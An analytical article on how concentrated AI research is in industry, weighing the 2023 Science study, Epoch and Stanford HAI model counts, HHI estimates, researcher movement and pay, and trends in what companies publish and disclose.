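# Industry's share of AI research talent, data and publication as a measure of concentration

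## The 2023 Science study and how to read its percentages

Most artificial intelligence (AI) research takes place in universities and company laboratories, and a smaller part in government and non-profit institutes. Universities and companies shared the work fairly evenly until the early 2000s, according to Brian Eastwood's article *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, from MIT's business school. By 2020 companies were hiring most of the new AI PhDs from North American universities. They now build nearly all the leading models, and they have data and computing power that universities lack. Some critics fear that research without a commercial payoff will decline, and others that a few firms will control the technology. Both groups tend to cite the same percentages, many of which come from a three-page article that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in the journal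 *Science* in 2023.

The old balance between universities and companies existed because research was cheap. A university group could write a program, try it on a public dataset and run it on machines that a department could afford. Company laboratories did much the same and presented their results at the same conferences.

Deep learning, the approach that took over in the 2010s, made AI research more expensive. It trains networks with many layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters, on very large collections of examples, and the results keep improving as the network, the data and the computing power ("compute" for short) grow. Companies were well placed for this because their products generate data and they can pay for the machines and the people who know how to use them. In 2021 the non-defence agencies of the US government allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent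 more than $340 billion. That comparison is lopsided because it sets part of one government's budget against global corporate spending. It is more informative to compare the US figure with the $1.5 billion that Google's parent company spent in 2019 on a single subsidiary, the AI laboratory DeepMind.

A large role for companies need not be a problem in itself. In pharmaceuticals, the private sector and public or non-profit funders each pay for roughly half of research, and their work is complementary, with universities looking for new drug targets and companies running the clinical trials. Thompson told Eastwood that AI work is harder to divide this way, because a new version of a system like ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was basic research that came from Google researchers in 2017 and went into products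 almost at once. Whoever leads in applied work therefore also has a strong influence on basic research, which is why Ahmed and colleagues thought industry's share worth measuring.

### Six measures, six proxies

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, the announcement from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Ahmed and Thompson worked, names compute, data and skilled people as three inputs that companies increasingly dominate. The article tracks only compute and people over time. For data, it gives the example of WhatsApp users, who sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020.

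The figure for new PhDs is the clearest of the set. Ahmed and colleagues had their best data for North American universities, where 21% of new computer science PhDs specialising in AI went to companies in 2004 and almost 70% did in 2020. These percentages show where each year's graduates went, not where the field's researchers work overall. A graduate who joins Google also counts the same as one who joins a ten-person start-up.

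The faculty figure is harder to use because the published chart gives no headcount, only growth relative to a 2006 level set at 1. Companies' hiring of AI research faculty away from US universities rose eightfold after 2006, far faster than the total number of computer science research faculty. If companies hired only a handful in 2006, an eightfold rise would mean a few dozen people. Losing them would hurt their departments but barely change a count of the whole profession.

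Ahmed and colleagues used parameter counts as a proxy for compute, comparing industry and academic image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. In 2021 the average industry model was 29 times larger than the average academic one. They also had some evidence that academics wanted more compute than they could get. Academic demand for graphics processors on Canada's national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about 20% of it.

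Parameter count was a defensible proxy at the time. It has aged badly. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A developer who doubles the text doubles the compute and leaves the parameter count where it was. Something like this has happened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that reported parameter counts have hovered near one trillion for three years while training compute kept rising. Size is no better as a guide to ability. On several benchmarks the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, a model with nearly 90 times as many parameters. And OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts of several of their most resource-intensive models, so nobody outside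 could now repeat the measurement at the frontier.

The most quoted output figure has the same weakness. Companies' share of the largest AI models, again measured by parameters, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The data came from a collection by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, a forerunner of the database that the research group Epoch AI maintains today. Ahmed and colleagues took the ten biggest models from each year and averaged over three years, so the 96% is based on about thirty models. It is a sound measure of who could afford to build very big networks in 2021, but it is little guide to AI research in general, most of which never involved them.

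Papers give a much less dramatic picture. In 2000, 22% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry co-author, and in 2020 the figure was 38%. The definition is generous to industry: nine university authors and one company employee make an "industry" paper, and so does a doctoral student who writes up a summer internship. Ahmed and colleagues tried other definitions and got substantially similar results, which makes the upward trend believable. The level still needs care. Even with the generous definition, 62% of the papers in 2020 had no company author at all. (When Eastwood writes that the number of such papers has nearly doubled, this should be the share; the number depends on how much the conferences grew.)

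The last measure concerns benchmarks, fixed tests that researchers use to compare their systems. Ahmed and colleagues took 20 of them, from image recognition and machine translation to robotics and common-sense reasoning, and tracked who held the best result over time. Companies, alone or with universities, led 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020. In sentiment analysis, which judges the emotional tone of a text, universities led 77% of the time until 2017 but have not led on their own at any point since 2020.

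People who repeat the 91% figure tend to leave out the words "or together with universities". Eastwood, for example, attributes the figure to industry without mentioning joint work. Time in the lead is also a slightly odd measure, because a record on a test that people no longer care about can stand for years and keep adding to its holder's total.

### The industry share in 2025

The usual source for a more recent figure is Epoch AI's database of notable models. Stanford HAI counts 95 such models for 2025. Companies alone made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Joint teams from companies and universities made five, other organizations two, and academia one.

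The 96% for 2021 is industry's share of the ten models with the most parameters that year, while this 91.6% is its share of the models Epoch's staff judged notable. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that industry's share has fallen.

Epoch AI's criteria for marking a model as notable favour companies. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), a model qualifies if it improved on the state of the art, drew many citations, had historical significance, reached over a million monthly users, or cost over a million dollars to train. Few university projects will ever meet either of the last two criteria. Academic models are most likely to qualify through citations, which take years to build up, so some from 2025 may well join the list after Stanford HAI's February 2026 snapshot. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the 3,731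 models in the database as notable, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is a manual selection, not a census.

The industry share also depends on how each source counts joint work. The *Science* study counts a conference paper as industry even if only one of its ten authors works at a company. Epoch counts a model as a collaboration only when each side supplies at least 30% of the authors, as Our World in Data explains, so a model with one university author in ten still counts as industry. Both rules raise the industry share. Stanford's separate tally by organization suggests that the sector figure leaves out some university work. Four universities share nine credits in that tally, although the sector chart has only one purely academic model.

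Even if every doubtful case were counted as a university model, companies would still make the large majority of the models that people use and that set records. The "over 90%" figure fairly describes a list of models chosen for scale and success, but it is a poor estimate of industry's share of AI research as a whole.

### From industry share to firm concentration

Towards the end of their article, Ahmed and colleagues warn that industry's position could give "a small number of technology firms" enormous power over the direction of society. They may be right, but their six measures cannot show it, because all of them compare companies as a group with universities as a group rather than companies with each other. The industry share is the percentage of people, papers or models that belongs to companies, however many there are, whereas firm concentration is the degree to which a few companies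 hold the total.

Economists usually measure firm concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. It ranges from near 0 for many tiny firms to 10,000 for a single firm with the whole market. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission gives the example of five equal firms, which score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

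Industry made 87 models in 2025, a share of 91.6%. That share would be the same whether 87 different companies had made one model each or one company had made them all, but the companies' squared shares would total about 96 in the first case and about 8,390 in the second.

The real distribution lies in between, and a good deal closer to the low end. Stanford's tally by organization gives this:

| Developer | Notable models, 2025 | Share of 95 | Share squared |
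|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 20.0% | 400 |
| Google | 12 | 12.6% | 160 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 11.6% | 134 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7.4% | 54 |
| xAI | 5 | 5.3% | 28 |
| 15 others, with one to four each | 36 | 37.9% | 117 |
| **HHI** | | | **about 890** |

The three largest developers have 44% of the models, but the HHI is only about 900, the same as for eleven equal firms. The listed credits add up to 90, and the remaining five are assumed to belong to developers too small to matter. If five developers had one model each, the index would rise by about five points. Including the universities and one non-profit has a larger effect. Without them, and with the 80 models of the 15 listed companies as the total, the HHI rises to about 1,220.

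American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. They set that threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned to it in 2023, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a merger in the European Union that leaves the HHI below 1,000 is unlikely to raise concerns, under both the older guidelines and the draft that the European Commission published in April 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission has since adopted new guidelines for mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027. An HHI of 900 is below both thresholds, while the companies-only figure of 1,220 is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

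But regulators wrote these thresholds for markets in which customers choose between substitutes, and a list of notable models is not such a market. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collects several warnings from his profession on this point, including that a rise in concentration can mean better firms are winning customers, and that the verdict often depends on how the market is defined.

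### What happens when models stop counting equally

The bigger problem with the 900 is that it gives every model the same weight. LG AI Research counts as a larger developer than Meta for 2025, with four notable models to Meta's three, even though Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's AI laboratory was using computing capacity equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of that year. If the companies with the most models also have the most users per model, counting models equally will understate concentration. It can also overstate concentration, since a company that releases frequent small updates gets more entries than one that releases a single large model a year.

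Several researchers have published figures with other weights or other samples, and they are all over the place:

| What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|
| Links between organizations in the AI-model part of the supply chain | 360 |
| Count of 164 "frontier" models, 2025 | about 490 |
| Count of 95 notable models, 2025 | about 890 |
| Use through the platform OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Market shares in language-model services, early 2026 | 2,086 |
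| Compute use among five leading laboratories, end of 2025 | about 2,220 |

The two counts of models differ mainly because Akimitsu's sample of Epoch's data is wider and so includes more small developers. His usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to many different models. No provider has a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic. But Chinese developers account for about 66% of that traffic, which suggests that the service's users are unusual, and the traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. Akimitsu himself calls the figure a snapshot of one platform.

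*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the prices of language-model services, reports a much higher index, which fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026 as OpenAI's market share dropped from 65% to 34% and that of the Chinese company DeepSeek rose from zero to 13%. The paper labels the latest figure "moderately concentrated", following the 2010 guidelines, but under the current ones 2,086 is highly concentrated. An index weighted by business can therefore be above the US threshold for high concentration while an index weighted by model count is at half that threshold in the same period.

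The lowest number in the table can mislead. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the whole supply chain as highly concentrated, although its HHI figures are low (360 for models, 540 for compute and hardware), because it relies on other statistics. Among 740 organizations in compute and hardware, the top tenth holds about 86% of the links, but that tenth is 74 organizations, too many to resemble a cartel. The HHI is low because there are many large organizations, and the top tenth's share is high because there is a long tail of very small ones.

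Measured concentration in compute depends heavily on the total used to calculate each firm's share. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) give an HHI of about 2,220 among the five, but five equal firms would score 2,000. Of all the AI compute in the world, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the five together use about 36%, and their squared shares add up to less than 300. Epoch AI likewise estimates that OpenAI accounts for 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute and the leading laboratories combined for probably under half, though their share could be larger within a few years.

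Weighting by scientific influence puts yet another set of companies ahead. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared firms by publications, citations, largest training runs, and how often the biggest language models adopted each firm's inventions. Google and Microsoft led in numbers of papers and citations. Google was far ahead on adoption, with OpenAI's inventions used about a third as often, and most of the inventions the study identified came from Google, OpenAI and Meta. By that measure, the field in 2023 was much more concentrated than a count of models would suggest. But OpenAI, founded in 2015, had already overtaken Google's laboratories in training compute, and Anthropic, which emerged in 2021, was close behind them. An HHI for a single year does not capture such turnover.

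## The movement of AI researchers from universities to companies

The number of researchers who work at companies is a stock, and the number who move there each year is a flow. The two need not change together, because companies can raise their share of the stock without hiring any professors if they recruit enough people from elsewhere. The *Science* study's two figures on people, for new PhDs and faculty hires, were both flows, and good data on the stock came three years later.

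*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 by linking a database of academic papers to confidential Census Bureau records of their employers and pay. Most earlier work relied on surveys or on the affiliations printed on papers. Affiliations are a poor way to follow researchers into companies, because many stop publishing once they get there. The matching identified only 63% of paper-author pairs, but the rate was stable over the period.

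A person counts as an AI researcher in this study if the field they have published in most is AI or a neighbouring subject, such as computer vision, data science or mathematical optimization. This definition excludes engineers who build AI systems but have never written a paper.

### Where researchers work

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, so a researcher who leaves a medical school for a hospital counts as having moved to industry. Healthcare was a common destination for researchers over 45, while those under 30 mostly went to the information sector and to professional services, which include much of the computing business.

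The number of AI researchers in universities grew, but universities' share fell because the number in industry grew about twice as fast. Akcigit and colleagues count about 3,800 AI researchers in academic jobs in the early 2000s and 12,000 in 2020–21, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. Some of the academic growth consists of PhD students and adjunct teachers, whom they count alongside professors.

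By the same counts, little of industry's growth came from people leaving university jobs. Of the 42,000 researchers, 28,000 worked in industry at some point over the two decades and 20,500 in academia. Only about 6,500 can have worked in both, so more than three quarters of the industry researchers have no recorded academic job. Some of them were surely PhD students on stipends, which the employment records often miss, and others will have left university before 2001 or before their first paper. Even so, "brain drain" is a misleading name for most of what happened, because companies mainly hired people who had never been on a university's payroll as published researchers.

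### Who leaves, and for how much money

The transition rate, the percentage of university researchers who move to a job outside universities in a given period, rose from 2.2% in the early 2010s to 3.4% in 2021. Of about 12,000 researchers, 3.4% is roughly 400 a year. Most of them are young. The rate for researchers under 40 rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, about six times the rate for older colleagues. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

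After 2017, the rate at which young researchers moved to "incumbents", firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, which favoured companies that already had data and computers. Part of the rise may instead come from how firms are classified. Google was founded in 1998, so it could have become an incumbent in 2018, just after the rise began. Meta, founded in 2004, is too young to count as an incumbent at any point in the data, while a large, old bank or hospital chain does count. The result shows what kind of firm hires researchers but does not give any single firm's share.

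The pay figures are dramatic at the top:

| Annual earnings of AI researchers, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Academia, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The pay gap between industry and universities at the top 1% grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by only 75%. The industry figures are probably too low, since they count shares and options only once these become wages. But the top 1% is only about 225 of 22,500 people, and the typical mover gained far less. Three years after the move, people who had left for industry earned 63% more than similar people who had changed universities. For scientists in general, that premium was 23%.

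Pay offers have grown since the period the data cover. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, mention a package of $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered to one researcher. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than twenty times the top 1% figure for 2021. However, the researcher had co-founded a start-up, so this was one company recruiting from another. Such moves don't change industry's share of researchers, but they can substantially change how concentrated researchers are among firms.

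### What movers produce

Akcigit and colleagues studied how a move affects a researcher's work using an event study, which compares people's output before and after a change with a known date. They compared people who left a university for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university to another in the same years. They chose other job changers for the comparison, rather than people who stayed put, because anyone who changes jobs may be unusual in some way.

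1. Everyone in the comparison had worked in universities for four years before the move. The industry group then had to stay outside universities for four years, and the other group had to stay inside.
2. The baseline is two years before the move. The year just before it is left out, since people who are looking for a job may let their work slide.
3. For each person, the regression takes the change in papers, patents and earnings from that baseline.
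4. It then compares the two groups' changes among people of the same age and field in the same year. The difference is the estimated effect of going to industry.

For papers and patents the regression works in ratios, so a coefficient β stands for a proportional change of exp(β) − 1. Three years after the move the coefficients give

papers: exp(−1.04) − 1 ≈ −0.65, a fall of 65%

patents: exp(1.84) − 1 ≈ 5.30, a rise of 530%.

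The percentage increase in patents is large because movers started with almost none. Before leaving, they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applied to those levels, the percentage changes imply about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents a year after the move, which is 1.35 fewer papers and about a third of a patent more. The patent estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range for the increase of about 120% to 1,700%, compared with a fall of 57% to 71% for papers.

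The fall in papers grows from 25% in the year of the move to 49%, 59% and then 65% in the following years, presumably because work begun at the university keeps coming out for a while. The chance of publishing anything in a given year drops by 30 percentage points. The paper calls this a one-third reduction, but the chance was 65% before the move, so the reduction is nearly half.

The 65% figure describes researchers who leave for good, and their new employers probably caused part of it. Before the move, the two groups were on similar trends, which supports a causal explanation, but the people who later changed universities were writing 3.39 papers a year, compared with 2.09 for those who left for industry. Selection therefore remains possible. A researcher who is tired of writing papers and wants to build products will look the same in these data as one whose employer forbids publication.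 The four-year rule also removes everyone who tried industry and soon came back, and those people may well have kept publishing.

The other serious limit is that the records stop in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the hiring that followed it.

### New PhDs since 2022

A more recent series, covering new PhDs, shows the opposite trend, with industry's share falling. In 2024, 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and 31.59% to academia, according to Stanford HAI. The same chapter also gives the industry share as 65%, down from a peak of 77% in 2022, but its summary says the share "has stayed flat". An earlier edition, quoted by the Chinese technology site ifanr in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), gave the 2022 share as 70.7%.

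These figures can all be reconciled from the graduate counts in the chapter's chart:

| New AI PhDs | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To industry | 280 | 288 |
| To academia | 79 | 145 |
| To government | 3 | 9 |
| Industry share of these three groups | 77% | 65% |
| Industry share of all new AI PhDs | 70.7% | 62.75% |

The lower percentages are shares of a total that includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position. Industry's share fell by 12 points on one base and 8 on the other. The 77% and 62.75% figures use different bases, so the 14-point difference between them does not measure the fall. The number of graduates that companies hired stayed flat, and most of the growth was in academia. Industry's share is now somewhat below the almost 70% that Ahmed and colleagues reported for 2020.

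Stanford HAI writes that the increase in academic jobs challenges the story of a brain drain, but it does so only for new graduates. The survey doesn't track professors, and a university can hire more young researchers while losing senior ones. Some of the academic jobs are presumably temporary postdoctoral posts, whose holders may join a company two years later. The counts also don't show whether graduates chose universities or failed to get an offer from a company. The increase is also small, with only 66 more graduates taking academic jobs in 2024 than in 2022.

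### The faculty moves of 2026

The evidence on professors moving to companies since ChatGPT's release comes mostly from journalism, which tends to cover famous people at the time they leave. The Atlantic's rough count, as reported by ifanr, found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. This total includes people who joined over a period of years, and it does not separate those who gave up their university posts from those who still hold them.

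The distinction between taking leave and resigning matters a lot for the 2026 cases. The most prominent case in the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who announced, minutes after winning the top award in mathematics, that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. The economists Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic, and Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google. All four are on leave from their universities.

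The news site The Information named four more professors, according to Zhang's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of its report. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic. It was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching, and the summary does not give the terms on which Li and Barkeshli left. Of the eight professors in the year's coverage of an exodus, five are on leave and none is confirmed to have resigned.

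A leave can turn into a resignation. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because it is hard to give up a company's resources and return to a group of students with very little equipment. In the older Census data, about 70% of leavers were still in industry after five years, which suggests he may be right, although the data cover everyone from PhD students upwards. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports that Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, has the same concern. Jones and his colleague Andrew Hall are away from her school this year.

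The usual statistics on AI researchers would miss several of these people. A count based on publication fields, for example, would leave out Tsimerman and probably the three economists. Companies now recruit from departments that were once left out of the debate about AI talent. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, written with Bharat Chandar, Frazier (2026) worries about how this recruitment affects the supply of experts who could govern the technology.

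### Those who stay behind

The best evidence on students comes from Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), which examined 211 AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. Universities that lose professors may also be declining in other ways, so the paper also tests for shocks to the city or the university, and finds them an unlikely explanation.

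That result bears on firm concentration more directly than most figures about talent. When fewer start-ups are founded, large firms face fewer competitors, but the industry share doesn't fall. The 211 departures come to about 14 a year across all the universities in the study, so losses that barely change a headcount can still have measurable effects.

Researchers who move to industry may also produce less novel work. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found this in *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers*, according to a summary by Akcigit and colleagues. Such a finding can cover only work that companies let their staff publish. If companies hold back their most original results, the published work will look less novel even if the research itself is just as novel.

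Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, fears that departures to companies with closed models will weaken Western open-source AI against its Chinese competition. Before Koyejo went to Meta, a doctoral student he supervised had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks researchers who haven't moved are affected too. He told Tiku that most researchers on his old floor at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic in the future, and that this can narrow what they study and recommend.

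### What researchers gain, and what can come back

Pay is only part of what attracts researchers to companies. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, said when she joined DeepMind that she needed its data, compute and budget to research the safety of the most advanced systems, according to ifanr. If she was right, the university lost a professor but the field gained research that would not otherwise have happened, a gain that a measure of papers per person would miss.

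Researchers can also divide their time between universities and companies. Before ChatGPT, many of the large laboratories let established academics keep a part-time university post so they could continue teaching (Fortune, 2025). Professors disagree about whether companies still allow this as readily. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the true figure is higher because Akcigit and colleagues could not see consulting income. Headcounts are poorly suited to people with two jobs. The Census study assigns each person to whichever job pays more, so a professor who spends two days a week at Google can be counted in a different sector after a pay rise.

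The other benefit comes from faculty who return. Gonzalez describes a good cycle in which professors go to companies, learn how things work there and bring that knowledge back to their students. Based on the Census figures, up to 30% of those who left may have returned within five years. Gonzalez doubts that the cycle will last, but nobody will know whether it held for faculty who left in 2026 until their leaves end.

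### AI systems as research labour

All of these counts are based on the assumption that people do the research, which is less and less true in the leading companies. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August.

OpenAI instead measures the work done by its AI agents, which do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day that the median researcher works. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, mostly coding, evaluations and monitoring experiments, and does not mean that the agents could replace three researchers. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, according to Fortune (2026). Over 250 working days that is more than $150,000, about what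 an AI researcher in industry earned on average in the 2010s.

Agents are doing more of the work, but research has not sped up by the same amount. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) cites Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which describes the company's research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. The models are getting better at the parts of research that need judgement, however. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

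A company with enough compute can add research capacity by running more AI agents, without hiring anyone. One laboratory may therefore be able to do several times as much work as another with the same number of researchers, and a university that keeps all its professors can still fall further behind companies.

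## What companies publish and what they withhold

Companies account for 38%, 32% or 11.5% of AI papers, depending on the source. All three figures are reasonable, but they are shares of different totals, and each source defines an industry paper differently.

| Industry share | Papers in the total | What counts as industry |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | Leading AI conferences, 2020 | At least one author at a company |
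| 32% | AI papers in the US Census-linked data, around 2020 | Any employer outside higher education |
| 11.5% | English-language AI publications worldwide, 2024 | Companies only, with government and non-profits separate |

The 38% comes from the *Science* study and is the highest partly because that study used a generous definition. The 32%, up from 27% around 2000, comes from Akcigit and colleagues. The 11.5% comes from Stanford HAI, which counted a much broader set of about 258,000 publications in 2024, fewer than a quarter of them conference papers. Academia produced 68.1% and government institutions 12.4%. These shares leave out publications with unknown affiliations, which may be a large group, since 39% of that year's publications had no identifiable country.

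The definition of industry matters as much as the total. For the United States, Stanford HAI puts industry at about 24.5% and academia at 51%. Akcigit and colleagues count everything outside higher education as industry, which would give 49% on the same American data. (Stanford HAI's regional and world charts probably use different counting rules, because both could be right only if companies in the rest of the world published very little.) *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) searches authors' affiliations for terms that suggest a university or a government agency and counts the rest as industry, which came to about 19% of affiliations for 2000 to 2020.

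Of these figures, the one for conferences best measures industry's share of the research that the field pays most attention to, and the 11.5% best measures its share of AI papers in general. Neither measures industry's share of all AI research, because both leave out the work that companies didn't publish.

### How a lead can grow while the share of papers falls

Suppose that industry does a share *s* of all AI research and publishes a fraction *q* of it, while universities publish everything. Industry's share of papers is then

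*sq* / (*sq* + 1 − *s*).

If companies do half of the research and publish half of it, while universities do the rest and publish all of it, companies write 33% of the papers. If companies grow to 70% of the research but publish only a tenth of it, their share of papers drops to 19%. Someone who followed only the papers would wrongly conclude that universities were doing a growing share of the research.

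In the Census-linked data, industry's share of AI researchers rose 20 points, from 48% to 68%, while its share of papers rose only five points. Those shares imply that the average industry researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average university researcher at the start of the period, and about 22% as many by the end. Industry's share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95% over the same period. Secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap in publishing, since many industry researchers presumably build products and have nothing to write up.

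*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates how much published work is lost when companies hire researchers. It compares researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Those who moved then published less, which adds up to about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science. The missing AI papers are only 0.4% of the world's annual AI publications, too few to notice in the totals, but they would have come from researchers at the top of the field, whom companies often hired just after a publishing success.

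Stanford HAI's annual list of the 100 most-cited AI papers is a better place to look for signs that companies are withdrawing from publishing, because it excludes the many papers that few people read. Companies on their own produced 17 of the 100 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing. This is what one would expect if companies were keeping their best work to themselves.

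The drop fits the theory that companies are withholding their best work, but it could have other explanations. The six industry papers exclude those that companies wrote with universities, which are counted separately. Google appears on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five, so company researchers contributed to more than six. If companies wrote more of their papers with academics, the industry-only count would fall even if they withheld nothing. Competition also grew, with China's count rising from 33 papers in 2021 to 41 in 2024 and Australia's from 6 to 14. The 2024 list may still change as citations build up, although a delay that affects all of that year's papers equally wouldn't lower industry's count in particular.

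Measures of individual firms also miss what companies withhold. An invention that a company keeps secret can't count towards Cottier and colleagues' adoption scores, however much the company gains from it.

### What developers disclose about their models

A company can release a model while disclosing very little about how it was made. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open-source code, according to Stanford HAI. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. The 2025 total may have changed since, because the web version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models, while the PDF lists 50 and 30. Even if all 14 extra models came with training code, 73% of the larger total would lack it.

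Developers can release a model's weights without its training code, which lets people run and modify the model but not repeat its training. In 2025, the most common kind of release was access through an API, where customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the second most common was open weights with no restrictions on use. For several of their most resource-intensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the parameter count, the size of the training dataset or how long training took.

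The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what the company does about problems. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. Companies can then respond, and their responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

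The test also changed between the two years, so the fall does not mean that companies disclosed a third less. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could easily have lost points. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were reworked versions of old ones, often stricter. For example, in 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

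The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new, and they scored low: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% in 2024. In 2024 those reports had made new information public on about 17 indicators per company, so a company that stops writing them will probably score lower. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and lost 37 points. (Anthropic did the same and lost only five.)

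Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left out all three in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14, though both submitted reports. IBM answered the same questions and rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history, so companies evidently have considerable choice about how much they disclose.

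IBM probably had less to lose by disclosing information than the leading laboratories did. It sells mainly to other businesses, and it estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, which is very little compared with what frontier models cost. None of the three top scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) is among the 20 organizations that Stanford HAI lists as the leading producers of notable models in 2025. The four that produced the most, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic, are all in a middle group with an average score of 36. The simple average of 40 therefore overstates how open the largest producers are.

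### Company policies on publishing papers

Withheld papers are harder to count than withheld parameters, because outsiders don't know which papers exist. The business news site The Logic describes how American technology firms hired academics in the mid-2010s and let them keep publishing. Companies began to reconsider after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when it became clear that selling models could make them a lot of money. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, recalls that before then "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time".

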